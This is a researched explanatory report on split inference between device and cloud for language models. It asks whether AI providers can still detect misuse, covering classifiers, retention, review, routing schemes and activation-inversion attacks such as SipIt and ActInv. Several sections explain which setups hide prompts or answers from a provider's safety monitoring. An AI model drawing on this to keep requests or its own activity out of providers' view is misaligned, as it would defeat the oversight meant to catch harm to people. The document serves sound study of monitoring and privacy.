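# Split inference between device and cloud, and whether AI providers can still detect misuse

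## Background: split models and misuse monitoring

Split inference runs one AI model on two machines. The user's device computes the first layers of the model and a data centre computes the rest. The device sends its intermediate results, which are lists of numbers, and the user's text stays on the device. Engineers first split models to save time and battery power on phones. The technique now also attracts people who want to use large language models without sending their text to a cloud company.

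Suppose a user asks the assistant on a phone to write ransomware for an attack on a hospital's network. With an ordinary cloud assistant, the request reaches the company's servers as text. Software can check it before the model answers, and the company can store it so that an employee can read it later if something looks wrong. If the phone runs the model's first layers itself, the servers receive those layers' output instead of the text, which raises the question of whether the company can still detect the request.

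Whether an AI provider can still detect misuse of a split model depends mostly on who holds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the layers on the phone, where the last layers run, and whether the provider can trust the phone's software. No published study appears to have run a misuse detector on split-inference traffic, so any answer has to combine measurements on split systems with measurements on ordinary cloud models, and partly extrapolate from one to the other.

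### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights and Cunningham (2026) built a split system around it in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model looks up each token of the request in a table and replaces it with a list of 4,096 numbers, the token's embedding.

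The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B). In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, so that the numbers for "locks" come to reflect surrounding words such as "files" and "hospital". A feed-forward step then transforms each position's numbers separately. A layer's activations are the lists of numbers it passes to the next layer. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) writes the activations after layer k as hₖ = Lₖ(hₖ₋₁), where Lₖ is layer k and h₀ is the embeddings. Every hₖ has the same shape, with one row for each token and a fixed number of columns.

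An output layer turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The next token is either the one with the highest score or a random draw that favours high scores. The model appends that token to the text and goes through the layers again for the next one, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, and in a split system activations have to cross the network on every pass.

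The split point is the layer after which computation moves from the device to the cloud. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token of Mistral 7B take up about 8 kilobytes, so a twenty-token request becomes about 160 kilobytes of numbers, compared with perhaps a hundred bytes as text. People can't read these numbers, but under some conditions software can reconstruct the text from them, a procedure researchers call inversion.

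### Where splitting came from

In the mid-2010s, phone assistants sent photographs and speech to data centres for processing. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) measured how long each step took when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, classified a 152-kilobyte picture. The server's graphics processor needed 6 milliseconds, but uploading the picture took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and more than 870 over 3G. The graphics chip on a mobile test board could classify the picture without uploading it in 81 milliseconds.

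Splitting the network between phone and cloud worked better than running it all on either one. The early layers of an image network inflate the data and later ones shrink it, so a split somewhere in the middle leaves little data to send but much of the computation for the server. For AlexNet over Wi-Fi, the best split point made the task twice as fast as sending the picture to the cloud. The Neurosurgeon system looked for that point automatically by adding up the predicted times for the phone's layers, the transfer and the server's layers at each candidate, then choosing the smallest total. It could also minimise the phone's energy use instead. Across eight applications, it cut delay by a factor of 3.1 on average and the phone's energy use by 59.5 per cent. In their survey *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021) credit it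 as the first split-computing system they know of.

Neurosurgeon chose split points without regard to privacy. For many combinations of task, chip and network connection, the fastest option was to send the raw input or to compute everything on the phone. Both machines also held a complete copy of the model, so the scheme kept no weights secret. The gain from splitting came mainly from image networks. In the speech and language networks that Kang and colleagues tested, the data stayed roughly the same size from layer to layer, and the best split point was at the beginning or the end. The data also stays roughly the same size across the layers of today's language models, and their activations are far larger than the text they come from. Splitting a chatbot's model therefore does not reduce the amount of data to send, which was the original reason for splitting.

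A second line of work, split learning, started from data that its owners could not share. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed a way to train a network across two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice, for example a hospital, holds the patient data, and Bob has a supercomputer. Alice runs the first layers on her data and sends Bob the result. Bob runs the remaining layers, measures the error and sends back corrections for Alice's layers. Bob never receives the raw data, and he keeps part of the weights needed to use the finished model.

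Gupta and Raskar also sketched why Bob could not reconstruct Alice's data. He would need her weights, and even a single layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent arrangements for him to try. They conceded that Bob could build a decoder if Alice revealed her weights. An AI company that ships the first layers of its own model in a phone app would normally have those weights already, since it made the layers and has a copy.

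Hospitals also worried that the labels in the training data (a diagnosis, for instance) could be as sensitive as the scans. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) described a U-shaped arrangement in which the server returns its output and the hospital runs the last layers as well. A 2026 survey, *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the same arrangement in a language model, with the input and output ends on the device and most of the layers in the cloud. In this three-part split, the cloud handles neither the question nor the answer as text. In a two-part split, every layer after the split point runs in the cloud, so the cloud produces the answer. A company running a two-part split in the hospital example would still have the malicious program in readable form, even if it never received the request.

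### Why split a language model

Fan and Wang give three reasons, one of which is the burden on the device. *Splitwise* (2025), a system that moves the split point as conditions change, puts the memory needs of a model with 13 billion parameters at over 50 gigabytes, against about 8 on a typical mobile device. That is roughly four bytes per parameter, and compressed versions need much less, usually with some loss of quality. Limited memory explains why people split a model instead of running all of it on the device, but not why they would choose splitting over the ordinary cloud service, which burdens the device even less. Lower costs might explain that choice, since the data centre need not run the layers that run on the user's device, and *Splitwise* reports costs six times lower than with the cloud alone. Engineers are still working on the practical obstacles. *Memory- and Latency-Constrained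 Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (2025) deals with tight memory and delay, and *RAC* (2026) deals with compressing the activations.

Privacy is the reason for splitting a model that most directly concerns misuse monitoring. Cunningham gives the examples of hospitals, defence contractors, law firms and banks, which must either expose confidential material to a cloud model or use a weaker local one. Researchers disagree about how much privacy a split provides. Matsubara and colleagues expected some as a side benefit, because activations shaped for a task may lack the information needed to rebuild the input. Fan and Wang tested that assumption for language models and found that it often fails.

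The remaining reason is commercial. A company that has spent heavily on training a model does not want to put a complete copy on every customer's phone, and a split lets it release a few layers and keep the rest.

### What misuse monitoring consists of

AI companies use the word "safeguards" for several activities that need quite different information. Five of them matter for split inference.

Blocking happens while the user waits for a response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses versions of its Claude model as classifiers to detect particular kinds of harm during a conversation. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. To detect images of child sexual abuse, the company compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the uploaded file,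 with a database of known material. This comparison requires the file itself, because activations computed from the image would not match anything in the database.

Stored records let a provider check for misuse later. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Since June 2026, however, Anthropic has required most of these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026).

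The company's stated reason is the third job, finding patterns across sessions. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each attempt may look insignificant on its own. Our hospital attacker could also ask for the program in harmless-looking pieces over a week. To catch either, software has to compare many requests and identify which belong together. Businesses that build products on Claude can help by sending a scrambled identifier for each end user. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* says this lets the company locate violations more precisely.

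Human reviewers investigate after an automated system flags an exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers assess the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. OpenAI may then close the account, look for the user's other accounts, and notify the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Some investigations involve more than one user. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including an organised crime group reportedly based in Cambodia.

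Legally required reporting is narrower, and OpenAI cannot waive it. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI keeps flagged images for review and reporting even for customers with zero data retention. If there are signs of continuing abuse, staff investigate further and send a supplemental report, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

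| Job | What the company needs | When it needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking in real time | A reliable verdict on the request or the answer, and a way to interrupt the answer | Before the user has the answer |
| Keeping records | Prompts and answers, or data from which it can recover them, with account and time | From the moment of the request |
| Finding patterns across sessions | Comparable records of many requests, linked to accounts | Over days or weeks |
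| Human investigation | Readable text and its context | After a flag |
| Legally required reporting | The material itself and details of the account | Once the company becomes aware of it |

Blocking requires the least access to content. A program that reads activations and raises an alarm could in principle stop the answer to the hospital request without anyone recovering the sentence. An investigator needs the words, because an alarm alone is not enough to tell a criminal from a novelist or a security trainer. Pattern-finding falls between the two, since the company can learn something from a series of stored alarms from one account, though less than it would from the conversations.

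### Providers and hosts

In papers on split inference, "the cloud" can mean either a provider, which owns the model and is responsible for how people use it, or a host, which only rents out the hardware that runs someone else's model. Usually only the provider enforces a usage policy on the content of requests.

Anthropic's own 30-day rule applies when customers reach its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although on Amazon's and Google's services the stored data stays in the host's systems. Business customers can also store the data in their own cloud accounts, under an arrangement that Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's automated systems search that data for signs of misuse, and the customers' staff review what those systems flag.

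Cunningham's system has no provider in this sense. He ran the first and last layers of Mistral 7B on his own graphics card and the middle 28 layers on a rented one. Mistral published the weights but processed none of the requests, and the company renting out the card supplied computing power. If nobody was checking the text, hiding it from the host removes no safety check. A provider that moves the first layers of its own model onto customers' phones could lose checks it already runs, but it also has advantages that Cunningham's host lacks, including a copy of every layer.

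## What the device computes, what the cloud computes, and what each one sees

### One token in a two-part split

Fan and Wang call the device's share of a two-part split F_C and the cloud's share F_S, for client and server. If the model has n layers and the split point is layer k, then

F_C = Lₖ ∘ … ∘ L₁ and F_S = Lₙ ∘ … ∘ Lₖ₊₁,

where the small circle means that the layer on its right runs first and passes its output to the layer on its left. In practice k is much smaller than n. The device also has the embedding table, and the cloud has the output layer.

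Suppose the request for hospital ransomware is twenty tokens long. The first token of the answer then takes five steps:

1. The device divides the request into tokens and looks up their embeddings, which form h₀, a table with twenty rows.
2. The device runs its own layers to get hₖ = F_C(h₀), which also has twenty rows.
3. The device sends hₖ to the cloud.
4. The cloud runs the remaining layers to get hₙ = F_S(hₖ), and its output layer turns the last row into scores.
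5. The cloud picks a token from the scores and sends it to the device.

For the second token, the device looks up the embedding of the token it has just received, runs F_C on that single row and sends the result. It doesn't have to resend the first twenty rows, because both machines store some results of the attention step for every earlier token in what is called a key-value cache. The device keeps the entries for its own layers and the cloud keeps the entries for the rest.

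Each new token has to go back to the device, even though the cloud chose it and could look up its embedding, because attention in the device's layers uses the cache entries for the user's prompt. Those entries are on the device, and the cloud would need to know the prompt to compute them.

The activations hₖ are therefore all that the cloud receives about the content of the prompt. But the cloud picks every token of the answer, so it has the whole answer as readable text, slightly before the user does. Fan and Wang limit their study of privacy to the prompt for this reason. A provider that runs a two-part split can check the answer with the same text classifiers it would use on an ordinary cloud service, and can stop sending tokens if one of them flags it.

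Some answers reveal more about the request than others. A ransomware program is incriminating in itself, and assistants often restate the task before starting it. But if the user pastes in a plan of attack and asks whether it would work, the answer might be "yes, but test the second step first", which gives a classifier very little information about the request.

### Keeping the answer on the device as well

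*RAC* writes a model split into three parts as f = f_tail ∘ f_middle ∘ f_head, with the head and tail on the device. In Cunningham's version, the device embeds the newest token, runs the first two layers and sends the resulting 4,096 numbers to the rented graphics card. That card runs the 28 middle layers, using its own part of the key-value cache, and returns another 4,096 numbers. The device runs the last two layers and the output layer, picks the next token, and either starts the next round with it or ends the answer.

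In this arrangement, the cloud never receives tokens from the prompt or the answer. Along with the activations, each message in Cunningham's system carries a header that gives the dimensions of the data and marks it as part of the prompt or part of the answer. A session identifier links the messages of one conversation. The cloud can therefore count the tokens in the prompt and in the answer and record when the data for each one arrived. The activations may reveal much more, since a simple decoder that Cunningham trained recovered about 59 per cent of tokens at this split point.

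Split inference can hide more when the model is an AI agent that uses tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. *RAC* runs the tools on the device, along with the head and tail of the model. The cloud then receives the model's commands, and the web pages or files they return, only as activations. Those commands could be more useful than the original request to a provider trying to tell whether an agent is breaking into a computer network.

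In a three-part split, the cloud still helps compute every token, so a provider could end a conversation by no longer returning activations, but it would have to decide to do so without having read any of the conversation.

The cloud can still see the answer when the device chooses the tokens. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the output layer between the two machines. Each machine computes part of every token's score, and the device adds the parts together and picks the token, as in a three-part split. The device then sends the chosen token to the cloud, together with its guesses for the next few, so that the cloud can check the guesses and update its cache. The cloud ends up with the complete answer as tokens, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text. Whether a provider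 can read the output therefore depends on what the device sends back as well as where the last layer runs.

### Routing whole requests

Some systems use a small model on the device and a large one in the cloud, rather than dividing a single model between them. A router decides which model handles each request. *PRISM*, a research prototype by Zhan, Shen and colleagues, has three routes, including one that sends requests with little private information to the cloud unchanged and one that keeps very private requests on the device.

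For requests in between, the device replaces names, places, dates and similar details with random substitutes. In one example, a trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice becomes a trip to Bibury Town in 2006 with a friend called Monday. The cloud receives the altered request as ordinary text and drafts an outline. The small model on the device then writes the answer from the outline and the original request.

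The altered version is garbled, but the words around the substitutes stay the same, so the cloud can still detect a request for help planning a trip, and presumably also one for help writing ransomware. The ransomware request might not even take the middle route, because PRISM's risk score adds up weights for the personal details in a prompt, and many dangerous requests contain none. A request for malware that names no person, place or date would score close to zero, and the router would probably pass it to the cloud unchanged.

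When a request stays on the device, the provider receives no text or activations, but only the device's small model can answer it. Zhan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. Cloud answers averaged 8.14 and device answers 5.09. The device took an average of 17.8 seconds per request, compared with 5.1 for the cloud. PRISM's mixture of routes scored 6.88 and took 7.9 seconds.

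### Who has the text

The table lists what each machine has in five arrangements if both follow the protocol and nobody tries to reconstruct text from activations.

| Arrangement | Prompt text | Activations | Output text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the cloud | Device and cloud | Cloud, from every layer | Device and cloud |
| Two-part split | Device only | Device, from the first layers; cloud, from the split point onwards | Device and cloud |
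| Three-part split | Device only | Device, from the first and last layers; cloud, from the split point to the end of its own layers | Device only |
| Whole requests routed (PRISM) | Device; the cloud gets the full text, an altered text or nothing | Each machine has those of its own model, and none cross the network | Device; the cloud has the full answer, an outline or nothing |
| All on the device | Device only | Device only | Device only |

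Routing affects a provider's records differently from a split, because they stay complete for some requests and contain nothing at all for others.

### What a split costs in time

In Cunningham's three-part split, about 8 kilobytes of activations (4,096 numbers of two bytes each) cross the network twice for every token of the answer. Sending those 16 kilobytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes little more than a millisecond, so the volume of data is not the main problem. The device also has to wait for the messages to travel to the data centre and back before it can start on the next token.

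Cunningham measured an average step at 120.2 milliseconds, of which the network took 77.4. His own graphics card took 26.2 milliseconds to run its four layers and the output layer, and the more powerful rented card took 15.9 to run the other 28 layers. Packing and unpacking the data took about 1 millisecond. The split model produced 8.3 tokens per second, compared with about 39 when his own card ran the whole model. A 300-token answer would take 36 seconds with the split and less than 8 without it.

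Mistral 7B fits entirely on Cunningham's graphics card, so splitting it isn't necessary for speed. The added delay looks more reasonable for models that don't fit. Cunningham estimates that a 405-billion-parameter Llama model would take the cloud's processors 100 to 200 milliseconds per token, longer than the network round trip. The user would then get 3 to 5 tokens per second, and much of the wait would be there even without a split. These are projections, because he ran only models with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

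He also gives a formula for the speed at other network delays:

tokens per second = tokens gained per step ÷ (round-trip time + fixed time).

The fixed time for Mistral 7B is about 43 milliseconds. If the round trip took 20 milliseconds instead of 77, the split system would produce about 16 tokens per second. Switching to a two-part split would increase speed much less. The cloud would return only a token instead of another 8 kilobytes, but each token would still need a round trip.

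The route the data takes can matter more than the distance. Cunningham rented similar graphics cards in Texas from two companies. One sent all traffic through servers in Virginia, which raised the round trip to 200 to 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second. With the other, the round trip took 80 to 100 milliseconds and he got at least nine times that speed.

### Fewer trips and smaller messages

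Lookahead decoding produces more than one token in some round trips. While computing the next token, the model also roughly predicts tokens for several later positions, and the device saves short sequences from these predictions. When a saved sequence seems to fit, the device adds it to the text as a guess and sends the activations for all the guessed positions together. The cloud processes them in a single pass. The device then compares each guessed token with the model's output for that position and keeps the guesses before the first mismatch.

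Cunningham got 1.21 tokens per trip at the best setting, which raised the average speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second. In a separate comparison by type of text, computer code, which is repetitive and easy to guess, reached 10.5 tokens per second. Creative writing was slightly slower than without lookahead, because the extra data and computation took more time than the few correct guesses saved. Cunningham also reports 13 to 17 tokens per second, but on another host's connection. With the model set to always pick the highest-scoring token, he got identical answers with and without lookahead on four prompts for each of two models.

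Lookahead slightly changes what the cloud receives, because some of the activations belong to guesses that never become part of the answer. After a wrong guess, the device signals which cache entries the cloud should discard, so the cloud can separate the discarded guesses from the real text.

Making the messages smaller helps most on slow connections. At one megabit per second, 8 kilobytes take about 65 milliseconds to send, and a three-part split adds that delay twice per token if both directions are equally slow. Rounding each number from sixteen bits to four would cut the data to a quarter, but crude rounding makes the model much less accurate. *RAC* reports that rounding all the activations of GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a single scale reduced its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from about 81 per cent to under 2.

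A few very large values in the activations are probably responsible. *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* found that only about 0.0005 per cent of the values in Llama 2 13B exceed 100, yet limiting those values changed the model's accuracy substantially. When a scale with only a few steps has to cover the largest values, it can't distinguish between the small ones.

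*RAC* avoids this by sending only the differences between the new activations and similar earlier ones, which both machines store. For example, an agent that starts every request with the same instructions produces similar activations for them each time. When the cloud sends activations back, it can compare them with the ones the device just sent. While the answer is being generated, a small extra model predicts each set of activations from the previous ones.

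The differences are small enough that rounding them does little harm. *RAC* cut the data to about 28 per cent of its original size for the prompt and 25 per cent for the answer, while accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tests changed by between −0.4 and +2.5 percentage points. Across nine combinations of model and connection, the first token arrived 1.24 to 2.72 times faster on average. The cloud decompresses the data before running its layers, so it gets a close copy of what the device computed. The method also requires the cloud to keep activations from earlier requests, which a provider might want to do for other reasons.

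Li and colleagues use a small drafting module on the device to reduce round trips, and report up to 46 per cent less delay per token than a plain split. But their method is less private, because the cloud has to receive the tokens to check them.

### Why a provider would put few layers on the device

The device's memory is one limit on splitting a model. Cunningham's device needed 2.0 gigabytes for its share of Mistral 7B and 4.9 for its share of Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters. Most of the increase comes from NeMo's vocabulary, which is four times as large and makes both the embedding table and the output layer bigger. Even with only a few layers on the device, he estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 9 gigabytes there and a 405-billion-parameter model 20 to 36. A typical phone has about 8 gigabytes for everything it runs. A two-part split needs less because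 the output layer stays in the cloud, but the device's part of the key-value cache still grows with the length of the conversation.

Another limit is the risk that the model could be stolen. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) study how a company could run part of a language model on hardware it doesn't control. They assume that an attacker has unlimited time with the device and full administrator rights, and can read every weight on it. That assumption is sensible for an app on a customer's own phone.

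Their experiments suggest that a model's first layers are valuable. They took three language models, skipped one, three, five or seven consecutive layers at different depths, and measured how well each model still predicted text. Skipping early layers did severe damage, and skipping the last ones did less. An ordinary split puts those early layers on the customer's device. However, the experiments measured how badly a model does without its early layers, while a thief with a split app would have only those layers and would still need the provider's servers for every token. Each layer the provider moves to the device leaves the thief with less of the model to replace.

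In Cunningham's tests, his decoder recovered fewer tokens when the device ran more layers, and each extra layer added only about 3 milliseconds per token on his graphics card. A user who wants to hide a prompt would therefore prefer a deep split, but a provider that wants to protect its model would prefer a shallow one. A provider that also wants to monitor for misuse has a second reason to keep the split shallow.

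Refael and colleagues' solution runs most of the computation on the device. It breaks certain weight matrices into components and keeps the few most important ones only on a secure machine. Removing fewer than ten components from a single layer was sometimes enough to make a model useless. The secure machine uses random numbers to mask the activations it sends out, so the device can't work out the missing weights from them.

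In this scheme, both machines receive the user's input and end up with the output. If the secure machine is the provider's server, the provider can read the whole conversation even though the customer's device does most of the computation. A company can therefore save money by running its model on customers' hardware and still see all the text, unless it also chooses to hide the prompt from its own server.

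### Where split models are in use

Split language models exist mostly as research prototypes. Cunningham has published his code, so anyone with a suitable graphics card at home can rent a second one and run an open-weight model the same way.

Meta's *How an online gifting site is using Llama* (2024) describes how Untukmu.AI, an Indonesian gift-recommendation service, split its assistant between customers' devices and its own servers. The company wanted to use customers' personal data without having access to it. Its engineers first tried to run all of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, on customers' devices. Even a compressed version needed too much memory and computing power, and it gave worse answers. They then put one of the model's 32 layers on the device and the other 31, along with the output layer, on the company's servers.

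Untukmu splits the model into two parts, one on the device and one on the server, and the company has the output text. The device combines a question from Untukmu or a business partner with the customer's data and runs the first layer. The server picks each token and sends it back to the device. When the answer is complete, the server converts the tokens to text and sends it to the customer and to any partner that asked the question. Untukmu uses the text to search its database for suitable gifts, so the service would not work if the answer stayed on the device. Meta says the arrangement prevents Untukmu from accessing customer data. That claim is doubtful because only one layer separates the customer's text from the server, and anyone can download that layer's weights.

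Mobile network standards now also provide for split models. 3GPP, the body that writes the 5G specifications, lists splitting among the kinds of AI operation the network can support. According to the 3GPP text reproduced in itecspec's *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, the device runs a model up to a particular layer, and a computer in the network runs the rest and returns the result. The stated aim is to move heavy computation off the device while keeping the parts sensitive to privacy or delay on it.

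More detailed documents followed in 2026. ETSI's *Codec for Immersive Voice and Audio Services (IVAS); Performance characterization* (2026) is about AI for media, although its cover carries the title of a different document. It describes splits in which the phone runs the first part of a model and others in which the network does. Its examples include recognising objects in video, improving picture quality and translating speech during a call, but not chat assistants. A second specification, ETSI's *Functional architecture and information flows for AIML Enablement Service* (2026), includes commands that let software find, create, change and delete a split pipeline.

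The industry is also discussing a common format for the activations. *AI intermediate data format* (2025), a proposal to 3GPP from the wireless technology company Interdigital, would label each message with the split point, the type and dimensions of the data, and the compression method. The receiver needs this information to run the remaining layers. A provider would also need it to run a classifier on the activations, since activations from different layers are not interchangeable.

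It is less clear whether any of the large consumer assistants splits a language model in this way. An assistant that runs some AI on the phone and some in the cloud may instead use a small model for easy requests and pass difficult ones to a larger cloud model. If the phone sends the whole request as text, the provider can read it as it would on an ordinary cloud service.

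## Reconstructing the prompt from what the device sends

In a two-part split, the provider gets the answer as text but the prompt only as activations. If it also has a copy of the device's layers, it can usually recover the prompt almost word for word. Most of the evidence comes from security researchers, who treat the cloud as a potential snooper and call this recovery an inversion attack. A provider looking for misuse could run the same methods on its own traffic, although they take a lot of computing time.

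### Why activations identify the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost never become indistinguishable after a few layers of a language model. This holds even though some steps inside the model discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so two lists that differ only in size come out the same.

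Their theorem concerns r(s; θ), the final activations at the last token of a prompt s in a model with weights θ. If θ_T stands for the weights after T steps of training, then for any two prompts s and s′, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T).

Mathematicians call a function injective if different inputs always give different outputs. "With probability one" refers to the random weights from which training starts.

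The theorem applies to models that process text from left to right, as today's chat models do, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and that training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, which roughly means that it is so smooth that its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues checked that the activation functions in current language models meet this condition.

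The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so h is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making h zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region with volume into a set with none. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

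Different prompts also produce different activations at the split point, layer k. If two prompts produced the same activations there, the later layers would compute the same final activations for both, which the theorem rules out.

Computers round numbers, and rounding isn't smooth, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a model running on a phone. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore tested several models for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose activations are less than 0.000001 apart. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs in each model, and found no collisions. In Mistral 7B, the closest pair was 0.002 apart after the first layer and 1.27 apart after the last. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions either. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving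 two tokens the same embedding.

### Recovering one token at a time

The theorem shows that the activations identify the prompt, but someone still has to work out the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for doing this, SipIt, uses the fact that the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it.

SipIt starts with the first row of activations and runs candidate tokens through the device's layers until one produces a matching row. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search for each later position in the prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials. The twenty-token ransomware request would need at most 640,000 trials in Mistral 7B, whereas testing every possible twenty-token prompt would take about 10^90.

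SipIt usually needs far fewer trials than that, because it uses gradients to order the candidates. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it tried less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary per token on average. It recovered every token in both models, taking an average of 112 seconds for a ten-token prompt in Mistral 7B and 549 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large. On the much smaller GPT-2, twenty-token prompts took 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when trying candidates in random order.

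Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still works on inexact activations if the error in each row is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that position. SipIt needs a row for every position, since nobody has yet found an efficient way to recover a whole prompt from the last row alone. But a split system already sends a row for every prompt token.

### Recovering all the tokens at once

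Fan and Wang developed a faster method called ActInv. It searches for embeddings, which software can adjust by tiny amounts, and turns them into tokens only at the end. It has four steps:

1. Fill a table ĥ₀ with the embeddings of random tokens, one row for each token in the prompt.
2. Run ĥ₀ through the device's layers F_C and measure how far the result is from the activations hₖ that the device sent.
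3. Adjust ĥ₀ slightly to reduce that distance, then repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in all.
4. Replace each row of the final table with the token whose embedding is closest.

In symbols, the search looks for

ĥ₀* = arg min Dist(F_C(ĥ₀), hₖ),

where "arg min" means the ĥ₀ that makes the distance smallest. The token at position j is then

x̂ⱼ = arg min Dist(ĥ₀*[j], e_v),

where ĥ₀*[j] is row j of the table and the minimum is over every token v in the vocabulary, with embedding e_v. Fan and Wang measure distance by the angle between two lists of numbers, ignoring their lengths.

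The search only needs to find approximate embeddings, because step 4 gives the right token for any row that ends up closer to that token's embedding than to any other. Fan and Wang also measured how much inverting each component of a layer magnifies small errors. The non-linear functions magnified errors very little, although one might expect them to make inversion hard.

The tests of ActInv used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and four Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion. The device ran the first five layers of each model, and the cloud had a copy of those layers. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 general questions and instructions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of conversations between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens.

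For every Qwen3 model, precision (the share of recovered tokens that were correct) and recall (the share of the original tokens that ActInv recovered) were above 98 per cent on both sets. The smaller Falcon3 models did somewhat worse, and the 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest precision (95.7 per cent) and the lowest recall (92.1 per cent). The 10-billion-parameter Falcon3 model was above 99 per cent on every measure, so using a larger model doesn't seem to make the prompt harder to recover.

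Fan and Wang also compared ActInv with SipIt and three other methods, using AlpacaEval prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) trains a small model to predict the token behind each row of activations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) searches for embeddings as ActInv does, but assembles them from a limited set of building blocks to keep the search stable across many layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which users pool their graphics cards and each runs some of the layers. Its method also finds embeddings first, then uses a second language model to help choose the tokens.

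| Method | Length of prompts | Average of precision and recall | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Full | 43.08% | 0.22, not counting training |
| Dong and colleagues | Full | 88.32% | 7.43 |
| Qu and colleagues | Full | 98.48% | 9.59 |
| ActInv | Full | 99.52% | 7.20 |
| SipIt | Cut to a tenth | 99.69% | 4.92 |
| ActInv | Cut to a tenth | 99.65% | 0.78 |

Fan and Wang shortened the prompts for SipIt because it was so slow. SipIt repeatedly runs the device's layers on a growing piece of text, so its running time increases roughly with the cube of the prompt's length, compared with the square for ActInv. On a prompt of a few hundred tokens, the gap would be much wider than in the table.

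### More layers on the device

Fan and Wang tested whether a user could prevent inversion by running more of the model on the device. They used the smallest Qwen3 model and ran between two and seven of its layers there. ActInv worked so well on complete activations that differences between depths would have been hard to see, so they also set half of the activations to zero before sending them.

When the number of layers on the device rose from two to seven, precision on AlpacaEval fell from 99.8 to 77.7 per cent and recall fell from 98.9 to 69.8 per cent. On the medical prompts, precision fell from 99.9 to 86.8 per cent. Some of this drop comes from zeroing activations. With five layers on the device, ActInv's precision on AlpacaEval was 99.8 per cent when it had all the activations and 92.9 per cent when half were zero. Extra layers alone would probably protect the prompt less than the results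 for seven layers suggest.

Dong and colleagues reconstructed prompts from much deeper layers. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On short prompts in a 32-layer Llama 2 model, their method scored about 83 per cent after layer 8, 75 per cent after layer 24 and 56 per cent after the last layer. It also worked on long prompts. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical question with an F1 score of 86.9 per cent.

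Many of the remaining mistakes were near misses. In one prompt about a family conflict, the user had written "ex-boyfriend", which the model divides into several tokens. The method mistook the last token, "friend", for "boyfriend", which has a similar embedding, and returned "ex-boy boyfriend". Other errors were stray fragments of code or foreign words, but a reader could still follow the story.

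A phone doesn't have enough memory for half of a large model, and a provider has its own reasons to put only a few layers there. Companies are therefore likely to use the splits where inversion works best.

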